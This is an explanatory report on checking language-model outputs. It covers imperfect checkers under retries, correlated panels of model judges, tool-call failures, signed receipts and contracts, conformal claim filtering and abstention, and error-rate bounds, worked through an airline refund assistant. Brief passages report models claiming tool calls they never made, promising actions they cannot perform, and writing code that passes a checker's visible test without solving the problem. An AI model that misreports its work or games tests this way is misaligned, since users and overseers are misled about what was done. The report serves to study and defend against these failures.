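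| Hard (*p* = 5%), one attempt | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.5% |
| Hard, up to 20 attempts | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Hard, up to 20 attempts, *b* = 0 | 62% | 0 | 38% |

In the first four rows *b* is 5%. Retrying a hard question doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but it turns most of the abstentions into answers, and half of those are wrong. Retrying therefore makes the customer nine times as likely to get a false answer. When easy and hard questions are mixed, the easy ones tend to get an accepted answer early, so an answer accepted on the twentieth attempt deserves much less trust than one accepted on the first.

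None of this applies if *b* is exactly zero, as it is for a proof kernel without bugs. A rejected attempt then wastes only computing time. With 100 attempts, the system in the last row would answer 99% of the hard questions, all correctly.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem with real programming tasks. They let models retry until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. When they subtracted points for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing time was free. For a weak model, the best number could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good.

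They also found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that on the same tests, the chance that a wrong program passed (the false acceptance rate) rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings are consistent with the formula, because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose every right program passes. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and its wrong programs pass 31% of the time, about 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and its wrong programs pass 1.5% of the time, the share is about 12%. Since the false acceptance rate depends on the model as well as the checker, a developer who switches to a new model has to measure it again.

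An average value of *p* is misleading here too, because some questions are much harder than others. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right 27% of the time on average across 128 maths problems, but it almost never solves 44 of them. On those 44, almost any answer the checker accepts will be wrong.

Error messages can raise *p* with each attempt, but they can also help the model pass the checker without solving the problem. After the message "expected $240, got $165", the model could write a program that returns $240 for that ticket but is still wrong for every other delayed flight. The airline should therefore keep some test cases that the model never sees and run them after the loop ends.

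### Panels of model judges

For many questions, no program can check the answer, so developers often use another language model as a judge. A single judge may accept many wrong answers, and the natural remedy is to ask several judges and take a majority vote.

Taking a majority vote works very well if the judges err independently. Eleven judges that are each wrong 20% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 1.2% of the time. "Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs" shows that if each judge wrongly accepts an answer with probability *b* below one half, a majority of *K* independent judges does so with probability at most e^(−2*K*(½ − *b*)²). For eleven judges and a 20% error rate, this bound is 14%, far above the exact figure, but it shrinks exponentially as judges are added.

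The paper's experiments matched the theory, but they used simulated judges. Software flipped each correct verdict with a probability of 25%, independently of the others. The results confirm the calculation but don't show that real judges err independently.

If all eleven judges make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. Partial overlap also limits a panel's accuracy. Suppose one wrong answer in ten is so plausible that it fools every judge, and each judge independently accepts 11% of the other wrong answers. Each judge is still wrong about 20% of the time, but a panel of any size is wrong at least 10% of the time.

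Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven developers. The judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation *r* between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

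*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2. However many similar judges a developer adds, it can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Second set, same task | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on the main set. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some items are ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The judges may therefore be more accurate than these figures suggest, but that wouldn't make them independent.

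*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for product data from online shops. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a different developer's model helps more than adding another prompt. This panel did outperform each of its members.

Whether a panel helps depends on the questions. In Iyengar's analysis of eight real judges, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six. With nine verdicts instead of one, the panel accepted slightly more right answers but also more wrong ones, so the results barely changed. On hard science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the system's success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. A panel helps when it lowers the ratio *b*/*a*, which a developer can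 measure only with a collection of known wrong answers. For the refund assistant, a program that recalculates the refund would be a better check than ten more models.

### Choosing a tool and reporting its result

Even a perfect tool doesn't help if the model fails to call it, calls it with the wrong values, or misreports the result. Shanto and Ramanan (2026) studied all three problems in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, using a service that can prove a clinical analysis used a particular patient's data without revealing the data. Their main tests covered three open models on 75 requests, with five runs each. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, chose the expected tool first for 86% to 89% of requests, compared with 74% to 78% for Llama 3 8B.

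Some requests were impossible, such as exporting a proof as a PDF. Qwen and Llama called the nearest available tool for 9 to 11 of 25 such requests, depending on the set-up. Mistral Small never did this, but its replies sometimes included promises to do things it could not do.

The most instructive failure came from a default value in a tool for checking on jobs. The tool took as input which of three statistical analyses the job belonged to. If the model left this out, the tool defaulted to logistic regression and often queried the wrong server, which returned an error saying that it had no such job. This happened 267 times across four models when the job did exist. In 252 of these cases the model gave up after one call, and in 102 it began its reply by telling the user that the job didn't exist. The models had reported the error more or less accurately, but it came from the wrong server.

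Shanto and Ramanan then had the software fill in the missing value from its own record of the job. For the three main models, the number of these errors fell from 198 to zero. Another tool had no default and returned an error if the value was missing. It never queried the wrong server in Qwen's 24 calls. Stored values couldn't help when the model made up a value instead of leaving it out. Llama's 75 calls to download job "12345", which didn't exist, all failed.

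The airline could easily make the same mistake. If the refund program defaults to "no airline delay" whenever the model leaves out the cause, it will charge the passenger from flight 218 the $75 fee without warning. The program should either take the cause from the airline's records or not run.

Models can also report a result without calling a tool. In one set-up, Llama said in 5 of 10 download steps that the download had succeeded, although it had made no call. Shanto and Ramanan found these false reports only when the model could see earlier successes in the conversation, which it seems to have imitated.

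### Receipts and contracts

Software can catch invented tool calls by keeping its own records. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs each tool creates a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results and the main facts. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access. The model labels each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it, and the software compares the claim with the receipt. This takes less than 15 milliseconds.

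Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with deliberately inserted errors and 600 without any:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A web source that the model never opened | 78.4% |

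Each type had 200 cases, so the average detection rate is 87%, although the paper gives an overall rate of 91%. The system also flagged 4% of the correct answers. By the formula for accepted answers, if 10% of answers contained such an error, about 1.5% of those that passed this check would still contain one. But real mistakes may be subtler than inserted ones, and a receipt doesn't show that the tool's output was true. Copying the tool's results directly into the reply avoids misreporting them. In tests by Shanto and Ramanan, replacing the model's wording with fixed templates raised the share of requests that Llama completed from 68% to 78%.

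A receipt helps after a tool call, but a contract can also stop a bad call before it runs. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the software runs the tool, and a postcondition, which the result must meet before the system uses it. For a refund tool, the precondition might be that the booking number is in the airline's records, and the postcondition that the refund is between zero and the ticket price. The system keeps a separate list of facts that have passed these checks, and the model can't add to it directly.

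On a benchmark with realistic tools, the contracts blocked 29.4% of all calls. Preconditions stopped 17.6%, about half of them because the model had invented a value or a name. Postconditions rejected the results of another 11.8%, most often because they were empty. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate over three groups of tasks was 38% without contracts, 46% with preconditions alone, 53% with postconditions alone and 57% with both.

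Liu, Peng and colleagues describe this as a formal guarantee, but it covers only the conditions that someone wrote down. A valid booking number that belongs to another customer would pass the example precondition. A $165 refund for a passenger who should get $240 would also pass, since it is within the permitted range. The airline can add a condition for each of these errors, but it will have to keep adding conditions as it discovers new ones.

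### Trusting a faulty tool and ignoring a sound one

Models sometimes ignore a correct tool result. In Ren's tests, Claude Sonnet looked up the altered population figures for Egypt and Yemen and still answered from memory. Models can also rely too heavily on a tool that is wrong, to an extent that depends on the tool's output.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to decide whether pieces of code had a security flaw. The code came in pairs, one version from before a repair and one from after it. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were deliberately false, though a model could have found this out by reading the code:

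| Code and notes | Correct verdicts by deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, true notes | 75% |
| Flawed code, notes falsely stating that a safety check exists | 64% |
| Repaired code, true notes | 67% |
| Repaired code, notes falsely stating that a safety check is missing | 79% |

False alarms improved the model's accuracy because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it, but it tended to accept false assurances without looking. Liu and Gao fixed their prediction in advance, then repeated the test on seven newer models. On average, false assurances moved the verdicts towards the false claim by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. Some models were hardly affected, partly because they called nearly all code unsafe regardless of the notes.

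Giving two models notes of everything the analyser had correctly found raised their accuracy by only two points, which could be due to chance. Connecting a sound tool to a model therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, and developers should test the two together.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help either. The best instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of code, but the improvement disappeared on a second set. Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were wrong, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

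The message "no airline-caused delay on record" could mislead the refund assistant, because it may only mean that the delay code is wrong or that the search covered the wrong date. Before the assistant charges the fee, the software should separately look up flight 218 in the maintenance log.

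## Choosing when the system should withhold a claim

The maintenance log entry for flight 218 may be several paragraphs long, and no program can check exactly whether a summary of it is right. The assistant can still score each statement in its summary by how likely it is to be true, and withhold those with low scores. The score might be the model's stated confidence, or how often the statement reappears when the model answers again, as in the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested. Such a score doesn't come with an error rate, and a model that states 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses graded past cases to turn any score into a rule for withholding statements, with a known limit on the rule's average error rate.

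### Ranking a new case among old ones

Suppose the airline has recorded how late 99 flights left, and wants a figure that the next flight's delay probably won't exceed. If the next flight comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have the shortest delay of the 100, the second shortest, and so on up to the longest. So there is a 90% chance that its delay is among the 90 shortest, in which case it is no longer than the 90th shortest of the 99 recorded delays. The airline can use that recorded delay as its figure without knowing what causes delays or how they are distributed.

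The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The assumption fails if the airline recorded all 99 delays in July and uses the figure in January.

For a multiple-choice question, the same reasoning gives a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. But a customer who asks about a flight wants one answer, so a written reply needs a different approach.

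### Filtering an answer claim by claim

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, give a single answer and remove its least certain parts:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The software scores each claim. In the most successful version, the model writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of them that also contain the claim.
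3. The software keeps the claims that score above a threshold, and the model merges them into a shorter answer.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have graded claim by claim. For each of these answers, the software finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. Here is one such answer, about another late flight:

| Claim | Score | Grade |
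|---|---|---|
| The flight left three hours late | 5 | True |
| A fuel sensor had failed | 4 | True |
| Mechanics flew in from Denver | 2 | False |
| The crew had to be replaced | 1 | True |

The only false claim scores 2, so the lowest safe threshold is 2. At that threshold the filter keeps the first two claims and removes the false one, along with a true one that scored only 1. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold, at which the filter removes nothing.

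With 99 graded answers and a 10% error target, the software uses the 90th smallest of the 99 safe thresholds for every new answer. If that threshold is 3, the assistant shows only claims that appear in at least four of the five extra answers. If ten or more of the 99 answers contain a false claim that all five extra answers repeat, the threshold is 5, and the assistant shows no claims.

In general, for *n* graded answers and an error target α, the software uses the *k*-th smallest value, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For the proof, let *V* be the safe threshold of the new answer, which is still unknown.

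1. The filtered answer contains no false claim if the threshold in use is at least *V*.
2. The threshold in use is the *k*-th smallest of the *n* graded values, so this happens whenever *V* is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1 values.
3. By exchangeability, *V* is equally likely to take any place in the order. The probability is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

The proof does not depend on how good the model or the score is. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would have to remove far more true claims.

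The formula also gives the minimum number of graded answers a target requires. With 99 graded answers and a 1% target, *k* is 99, so the threshold is the largest value. For any lower target, *k* is 100, and there is no 100th value. The new answer has a 1% chance of being the worst of the hundred, and the other 99 don't show how bad the worst could be, so the method can meet the target only by withholding every claim. To avoid this, α must be at least 1/(*n* + 1), which means a 0.1% target requires at least 999 graded answers. Even then, a single confident falsehood among the 999 can set the threshold for every customer.

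Mohri and Hashimoto graded 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three tests. About a quarter of the short biographies contained no false claims. Filtering out around half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. For questions from Google searches and for competition maths problems, around 75% of answers contained no false claims before filtering. Removing roughly a quarter of the claims from the search answers and a tenth from the maths solutions raised each share by about 15 percentage points.

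### What the average hides

The 10% error target is an average over all questions, so it may not hold for a particular question or group of customers. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a single filter on eight subjects, aiming for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. With Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model, 88% of the filtered answers about movies contained no false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks did.

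The target is also an average over all the calibration sets the airline might have collected, so the one set it has may give a higher error rate. If the 99 answers are independent draws and their safe thresholds all differ, the binomial distribution implies that setting the threshold at the 90th smallest value gives a true error rate above 10% for about 46% of calibration sets, and above 15% for about 6%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because they tested on only 25 answers at a time.

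If the airline uses a stricter threshold, the 95th smallest value instead of the 90th, the chance that its true error rate exceeds 10% falls to about 2.5%. This lowers the average error rate to 5%, but the filter also removes more true claims. An airline that calibrates once and then serves thousands of customers should use the stricter threshold, because its error rate depends on the one calibration set it collected and could be higher than the average across possible sets.

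### Guarantees for each kind of question

Most questions are asked only once, so the airline has no earlier graded answers to them. Without strong assumptions, no method can guarantee a chosen success rate for every individual question unless it withholds nearly everything. However, a method can guarantee a rate for each group of questions. In the simplest version, the airline grades 99 answers about fares and 99 about delays, then sets a separate threshold for each group.

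Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, extend this to overlapping groups, such as medical topics and sources of questions. They fit a threshold that varies with chosen features of the question, and prove that the guarantee holds on average within each group. They also let the guaranteed probability vary between questions. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly all of GPT-3.5's answer. Lowering the probability to 63% let the system keep almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured success rates.

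A reader who can check the answer may find an accurate 63% guarantee useful, but it would not be enough for an airline that pays out money automatically. For that purpose, Cherian and colleagues made a more practical gain by learning a better score. At a fixed 90% guarantee, the filter kept 39% of claims on average with a learned combination of four scores, compared with 24% with the repeated-answer score.

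The adaptive method from Rubashevskii and colleagues doesn't need to know the groups in advance. A small neural network uses the wording of the question to estimate its safe threshold. The software divides each claim's score by this estimate, then applies a single conformal threshold to the results. Here are their results for Gemma-3 12B with a target of 80%:

| Subject | One threshold for all | Adaptive method | Separate threshold for each subject |
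|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |

(Each figure is the average share of filtered answers with no false claims.)

The proof for the adaptive method covers only the overall average, so the improvement in each subject was measured but is not guaranteed. The method's results also varied more between random splits of the data than those of the single threshold. Separate thresholds came closest to the target, and the airline can easily tell a fare question from a delay question, so it has little reason to use anything more complicated.

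All three approaches removed most of the text. With the adaptive method, Gemma's answers lost 81% of their true claims and kept about five claims each, yet one in five answers still contained a false claim. The filter has to be this strict because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. If an answer has 25 claims and each is independently right 95% of the time, only 28% of such answers are entirely true. For 80% of them to be entirely true, each claim would have to be right 99.1% of the time. Cherian and colleagues relaxed the target for their biographies to allow up to three false claims per answer, because the filter would otherwise have removed too much.

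Claims that depend on each other cause further losses. "You will get the whole $240 back" may follow from "the airline caused the delay", so it makes little sense to keep the first claim and remove the second. The filter in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) keeps a step only if it also keeps every step that step relies on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that this method removes up to 60% of true claims when the error target is below 10%. The 2026 paper's own score, trained to fit the dependencies between steps, kept up to 141% more true claims on maths problems.

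### Withholding the whole answer

A short answer often makes only one claim, so the system must either give it or abstain. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once and then ten more times. The model counted how many of the extra answers matched the first, and the system abstained if too few did. With 99 graded questions and a 10% target for wrong answers, their rule uses the lowest match threshold at which at most nine of the 99 questions get a wrong answer.

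On long answers, this method abstained much less often than one based on the probability the model assigned to its own text. On short answers, the two were about equal.

The rule limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes this from the share of given answers that are wrong. Suppose the assistant answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong. It has met the 10% target, but half the customers who got an answer were misinformed.

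The error rate among given answers is harder to control because it can go up or down as the threshold loosens. If the model's most confident answer is wrong and the next 19 are right, the rate starts at 100% and falls to 5%, and it may then rise again. Software that picks the loosest threshold with an acceptable rate on the calibration set will therefore tend to pick one where the rate is low by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case in which an earlier method fails for this reason, even though the calibration and test questions come from the same source.

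Their repair starts from a threshold known to be safe with some margin and loosens it only slightly. Suppose the target is 10%, and at the starting threshold the system answers 40% of questions and gets 5% of those answers wrong. With 999 calibration questions, one of their formulas lets the threshold move past at most 20 more of them, so the share of questions answered could rise from 40% to about 42%. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets.

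Another approach puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and uses the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes such a method, which aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability over the calibration set. Trying many thresholds raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong, so the bounds should hold for all of them at once. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of thresholds. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) compares such bounds with a cruder rule that answers roughly the more confident half of the questions, with no error target.

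None of these methods helps much if the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives the error rates of two models when they answer only their most confident questions:

| Model and language | All questions answered | Most confident 60% | Most confident 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 44% | 31% | 10% |
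| Qwen, Arabic | 57% | 49% | 35% |
| Jais, English | 63% | 59% | 45% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69% | 66% | 54% |

A hospital that can tolerate a 10% error rate could use Qwen for about 20% of English questions. Even on the 20% of Arabic questions where Jais is most confident, more than half of its answers are wrong, so it would have to abstain on nearly all Arabic questions.

### When the graded answers come from elsewhere

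A conformal guarantee can fail when new answers differ from the graded ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied this for models that answer from a supplied text. They used three kinds of task:

- biographies of 601 people, each with the person's Wikipedia page
- 1,050 competition maths problems, each with background knowledge that OpenAI's gpt-5-nano had written
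- 1,000 questions from search engines, each with a passage that contains the answer

The experiments covered 13 open models from four families (SmolLM2, Llama, Qwen3 and gpt-oss), with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. In the main tests of the filter, every model received a suitable text, so the results don't include search errors. gpt-5-nano split the answers into claims, graded each claim and merged those the filter kept.

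The first robustness test set the threshold using the 50 GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had graded for each task, then applied it to answers from a different model. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and it fell significantly on the maths problems. The filter did much better when the threshold was set using 50 answers from the same model as the test answers. The new model may not account for the whole drop, because the grader also changed, from people for the GPT-4 answers to gpt-5-nano for the others. Either way, an airline that switches to a new model or a new grading method needs a new calibration set.

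Some scoring methods, which used small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim, appeared to withstand the change. With Qwen3-4B, they stayed closer to the target but removed many more true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B, they did worse.

The second test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. As the share of falsehoods grew, the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. On maths problems, replacing 10% was enough to cause a rapid drop. Chen and colleagues then added falsehoods to the calibration set too. When 25% of the claims in both sets were replacements, the filter met its target again, but it left many more answers empty. When the calibration set contained too few falsehoods, the error rate stayed above the target. A developer would therefore have to guess how many falsehoods to expect, and a high guess would make the filter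 delete more claims.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so the usual measure counts it as a success. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers have at least one claim left, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. At high targets, the filter kept few of the true claims with every scoring method. It also can't add anything, so it can't fix an answer that doesn't address the question.

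More encouragingly, Chen and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better at scoring claims. On the biographies, the small support-checking models did at least as well as general language models. Chen and colleagues say the small models reduce computation by a factor of more than 100, but their own estimates imply a factor of about 29 for the smallest checker compared with gpt-oss-20b.

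### Reweighting the graded answers

If the airline knows what the new questions look like, it can adjust the calibration set without grading new answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. When setting the threshold, the software gives more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. It also adds one imaginary case that no threshold can satisfy and gives it as much weight as the heaviest real case. This makes the method more cautious when only a few old questions are relevant.

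Suppose the 99 graded answers cover 90 fare questions and nine delay questions, but after a storm, half of the new questions are about delays. Each fare question then gets a weight of 0.55 and each delay question 5.5. The imaginary case also gets 5.5, which is 5.3% of the total, so the airline can no longer promise an error rate below 5.3%. By a standard formula, the reweighted set provides about as much information as 33 equally weighted answers.

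Lin and colleagues tested reweighting on multiple-choice questions with six options. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of subjects with each of 16 open models. The system had to return a set of options that contained the right one 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction missed this target for some pairs with every model, and for more than half of the pairs with several models. Reweighting helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had done worst. It raised the median success rate for every model and made severe shortfalls less common, but it also made the sets somewhat larger.

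The theorem behind the method allows the success rate to fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave on old and new questions. Measuring that difference requires graded answers to new questions. If the airline raises its cancellation fee, customers will keep asking the same questions, so the classifier will detect no change and the weights will stay the same. But a model that answers from memory will still confidently give the old fee. Reweighting therefore helps when the questions change, but not when the right answers do. Lin and colleagues also haven't tested the method on free text, which would need different scores.

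### What counts as true

A conformal filter guarantees only that the grader who marked the calibration set would approve a certain share of the filtered answers. Mohri and Hashimoto graded the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier grading by crowd workers. They also counted subjective statements as true. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each medical claim with a reference answer, and some of those references were written by a language model.

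Chen and colleagues checked gpt-5-nano's grading by having two graduate students independently grade 200 claims from the biographies. The model agreed with each student on about 77% of the claims, while the students agreed with each other on 73%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model. But because the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, a guarantee about 95% of answers depends heavily on who grades them.

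If the grader passes false claims, the thresholds will be too low and the true error rate can exceed the promised one. A grader who is too strict only makes the filter remove more than necessary. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues correct for lenient grading by showing that the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers. When grading long answers, a common measure based on shared words made 45 mistakes in 100 cases that people had checked, while a language model made four. From those four mistakes, they concluded that the true error rate was at most five percentage points above the measured one. The airline can estimate its own correction by having a fare expert regrade a random sample of answers.

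An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true, so perfect grading still leaves a problem. GPT-4's answer to a question about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a request for more information. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed everything except a blues guitarist called Sleepy John Estes. The filtered text is true, but someone looking for a different John Estes would no longer learn that there is more than one.

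The refund assistant could mislead in the same way if the filter keeps the $75 fee but removes the exception for delays. The airline can prevent this by treating a rule and its exceptions as one claim, so the filter keeps or removes them together. If the filter removes the cause of a delay, the assistant should tell the passenger that it can't confirm the cause. Otherwise, the passenger might take the rest of the reply as the full answer.

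## Putting a bound on the risk of deployment

The refund assistant now looks up fares, runs its calculations through checkers and withholds doubtful claims. Some errors will still get through, and the airline needs to know how often before it lets the assistant pay refunds. It can find out most directly by having people grade a random sample of the finished system's answers, then using the number of mistakes to calculate an upper limit on the error rate.

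### What a clean test shows

Suppose graders check *n* random answers and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the error rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 3,000 error-free answers, the exact limit is 0.0998%, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. The 95% means that, whatever the true error rate is, this method will give a limit that is too low at most one time in twenty.

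Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula and warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless. Drug safety specialists call the approximation the "rule of three", and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 300 of the airline's 3,000 clean answers were about late flights, the limit for those questions is 1%, ten times the overall limit.

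If the graders do find mistakes, the limit is the error rate at which they would find that many or fewer only 5% of the time:

| Mistakes in 3,000 answers | Measured rate | Upper limit | Answers needed for "below 0.1%" with this many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 4,800 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 17,000 |

The airline has to fix the size of the test in advance and report whatever it finds. A system that errs 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 answers without a mistake. If its supplier runs ten such tests, there is a 40% chance that the system will pass at least one, and the supplier may report only that one. The result is also misleading if the supplier finds a mistake, repairs it and grades the same questions again, because the supplier has then fitted the system to the test.

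### When the grader makes mistakes too

If the grader misses a fifth of the errors, the airline has to divide its upper limit on the error rate by 0.8. A test of 3,000 answers with no recorded mistakes then supports a limit of 0.125%, and one with three recorded mistakes supports 0.32%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the airline needs about 3,750 answers with no recorded mistakes.

The deployer also has to measure how many errors the grader misses. It could add 50 answers it knows are wrong to the ones being graded. If the grader catches 40, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could be as high as about 32%. At a 32% miss rate, the upper limit on the error rate when the grader finds no errors in 3,000 answers rises to about 0.15%. The overall confidence falls to 90%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real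 ones, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

Language models often do the grading, and they flag right answers as well as missing wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from epidemiology. If the grader catches a share *s* of the errors, wrongly flags a share *f* of the right answers, and reports an error rate *r*, then:

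true error rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *s* at 80% and *f* at 1%, the grader would report a 1% error rate for a perfect system. If it reports 1.5%, the true rate is about 0.63%. People have to grade a sample to estimate *s* and *f*, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 of these human grades to get a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. That interval is narrow enough for comparing mediocre models but far too wide to support a claim of a 0.1% error rate. For rare errors, the airline should have a person review every answer the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it passes.

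The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same when the system being graded changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions. When Mistral Large graded answers from two models, *s* − *f* was about 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, where the grader did barely better than guessing. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so a value this small greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. In one comparison that used the same *s* and *f* for both models, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence after correction. An airline that replaces its model therefore needs to measure its grader's *s* and *f* again.

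### A claim of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. In an August 2023 press release, it announced a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, which it guaranteed by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It also advertised a far lower rate of "<1 per 100,000". The Texas Attorney General (2024) quoted that figure when announcing a settlement with Pieces in September 2024, and called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

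Pieces denied wrongdoing, said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true rate, but the amount of evidence the claim needed is easy to calculate.

By the rule of three, showing that the rate of severe hallucinations is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 graded summaries without a single one. If the graders miss a fifth of the errors, the number rises to 375,000. At five minutes per summary, grading 300,000 would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Supporting the earlier claim of 0.1% requires only 3,000 summaries.

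Pieces had produced enough summaries, at least a million according to its own press release. But these covered only about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each, and a system that misreads a patient's allergy in one summary may well repeat the mistake in the next. In the worst case, either all of a patient's summaries are wrong or none are. A clean sample of 300,000 summaries would then amount to about 21,600 independent cases, and the limit would be 14 in 100,000. To support the advertised figure, the company would have needed clean summaries for 300,000 different patients. The airline would overcount in the same way if it tested its assistant with ten questions about each of 300 flights and treated them as 3,000 independent cases.

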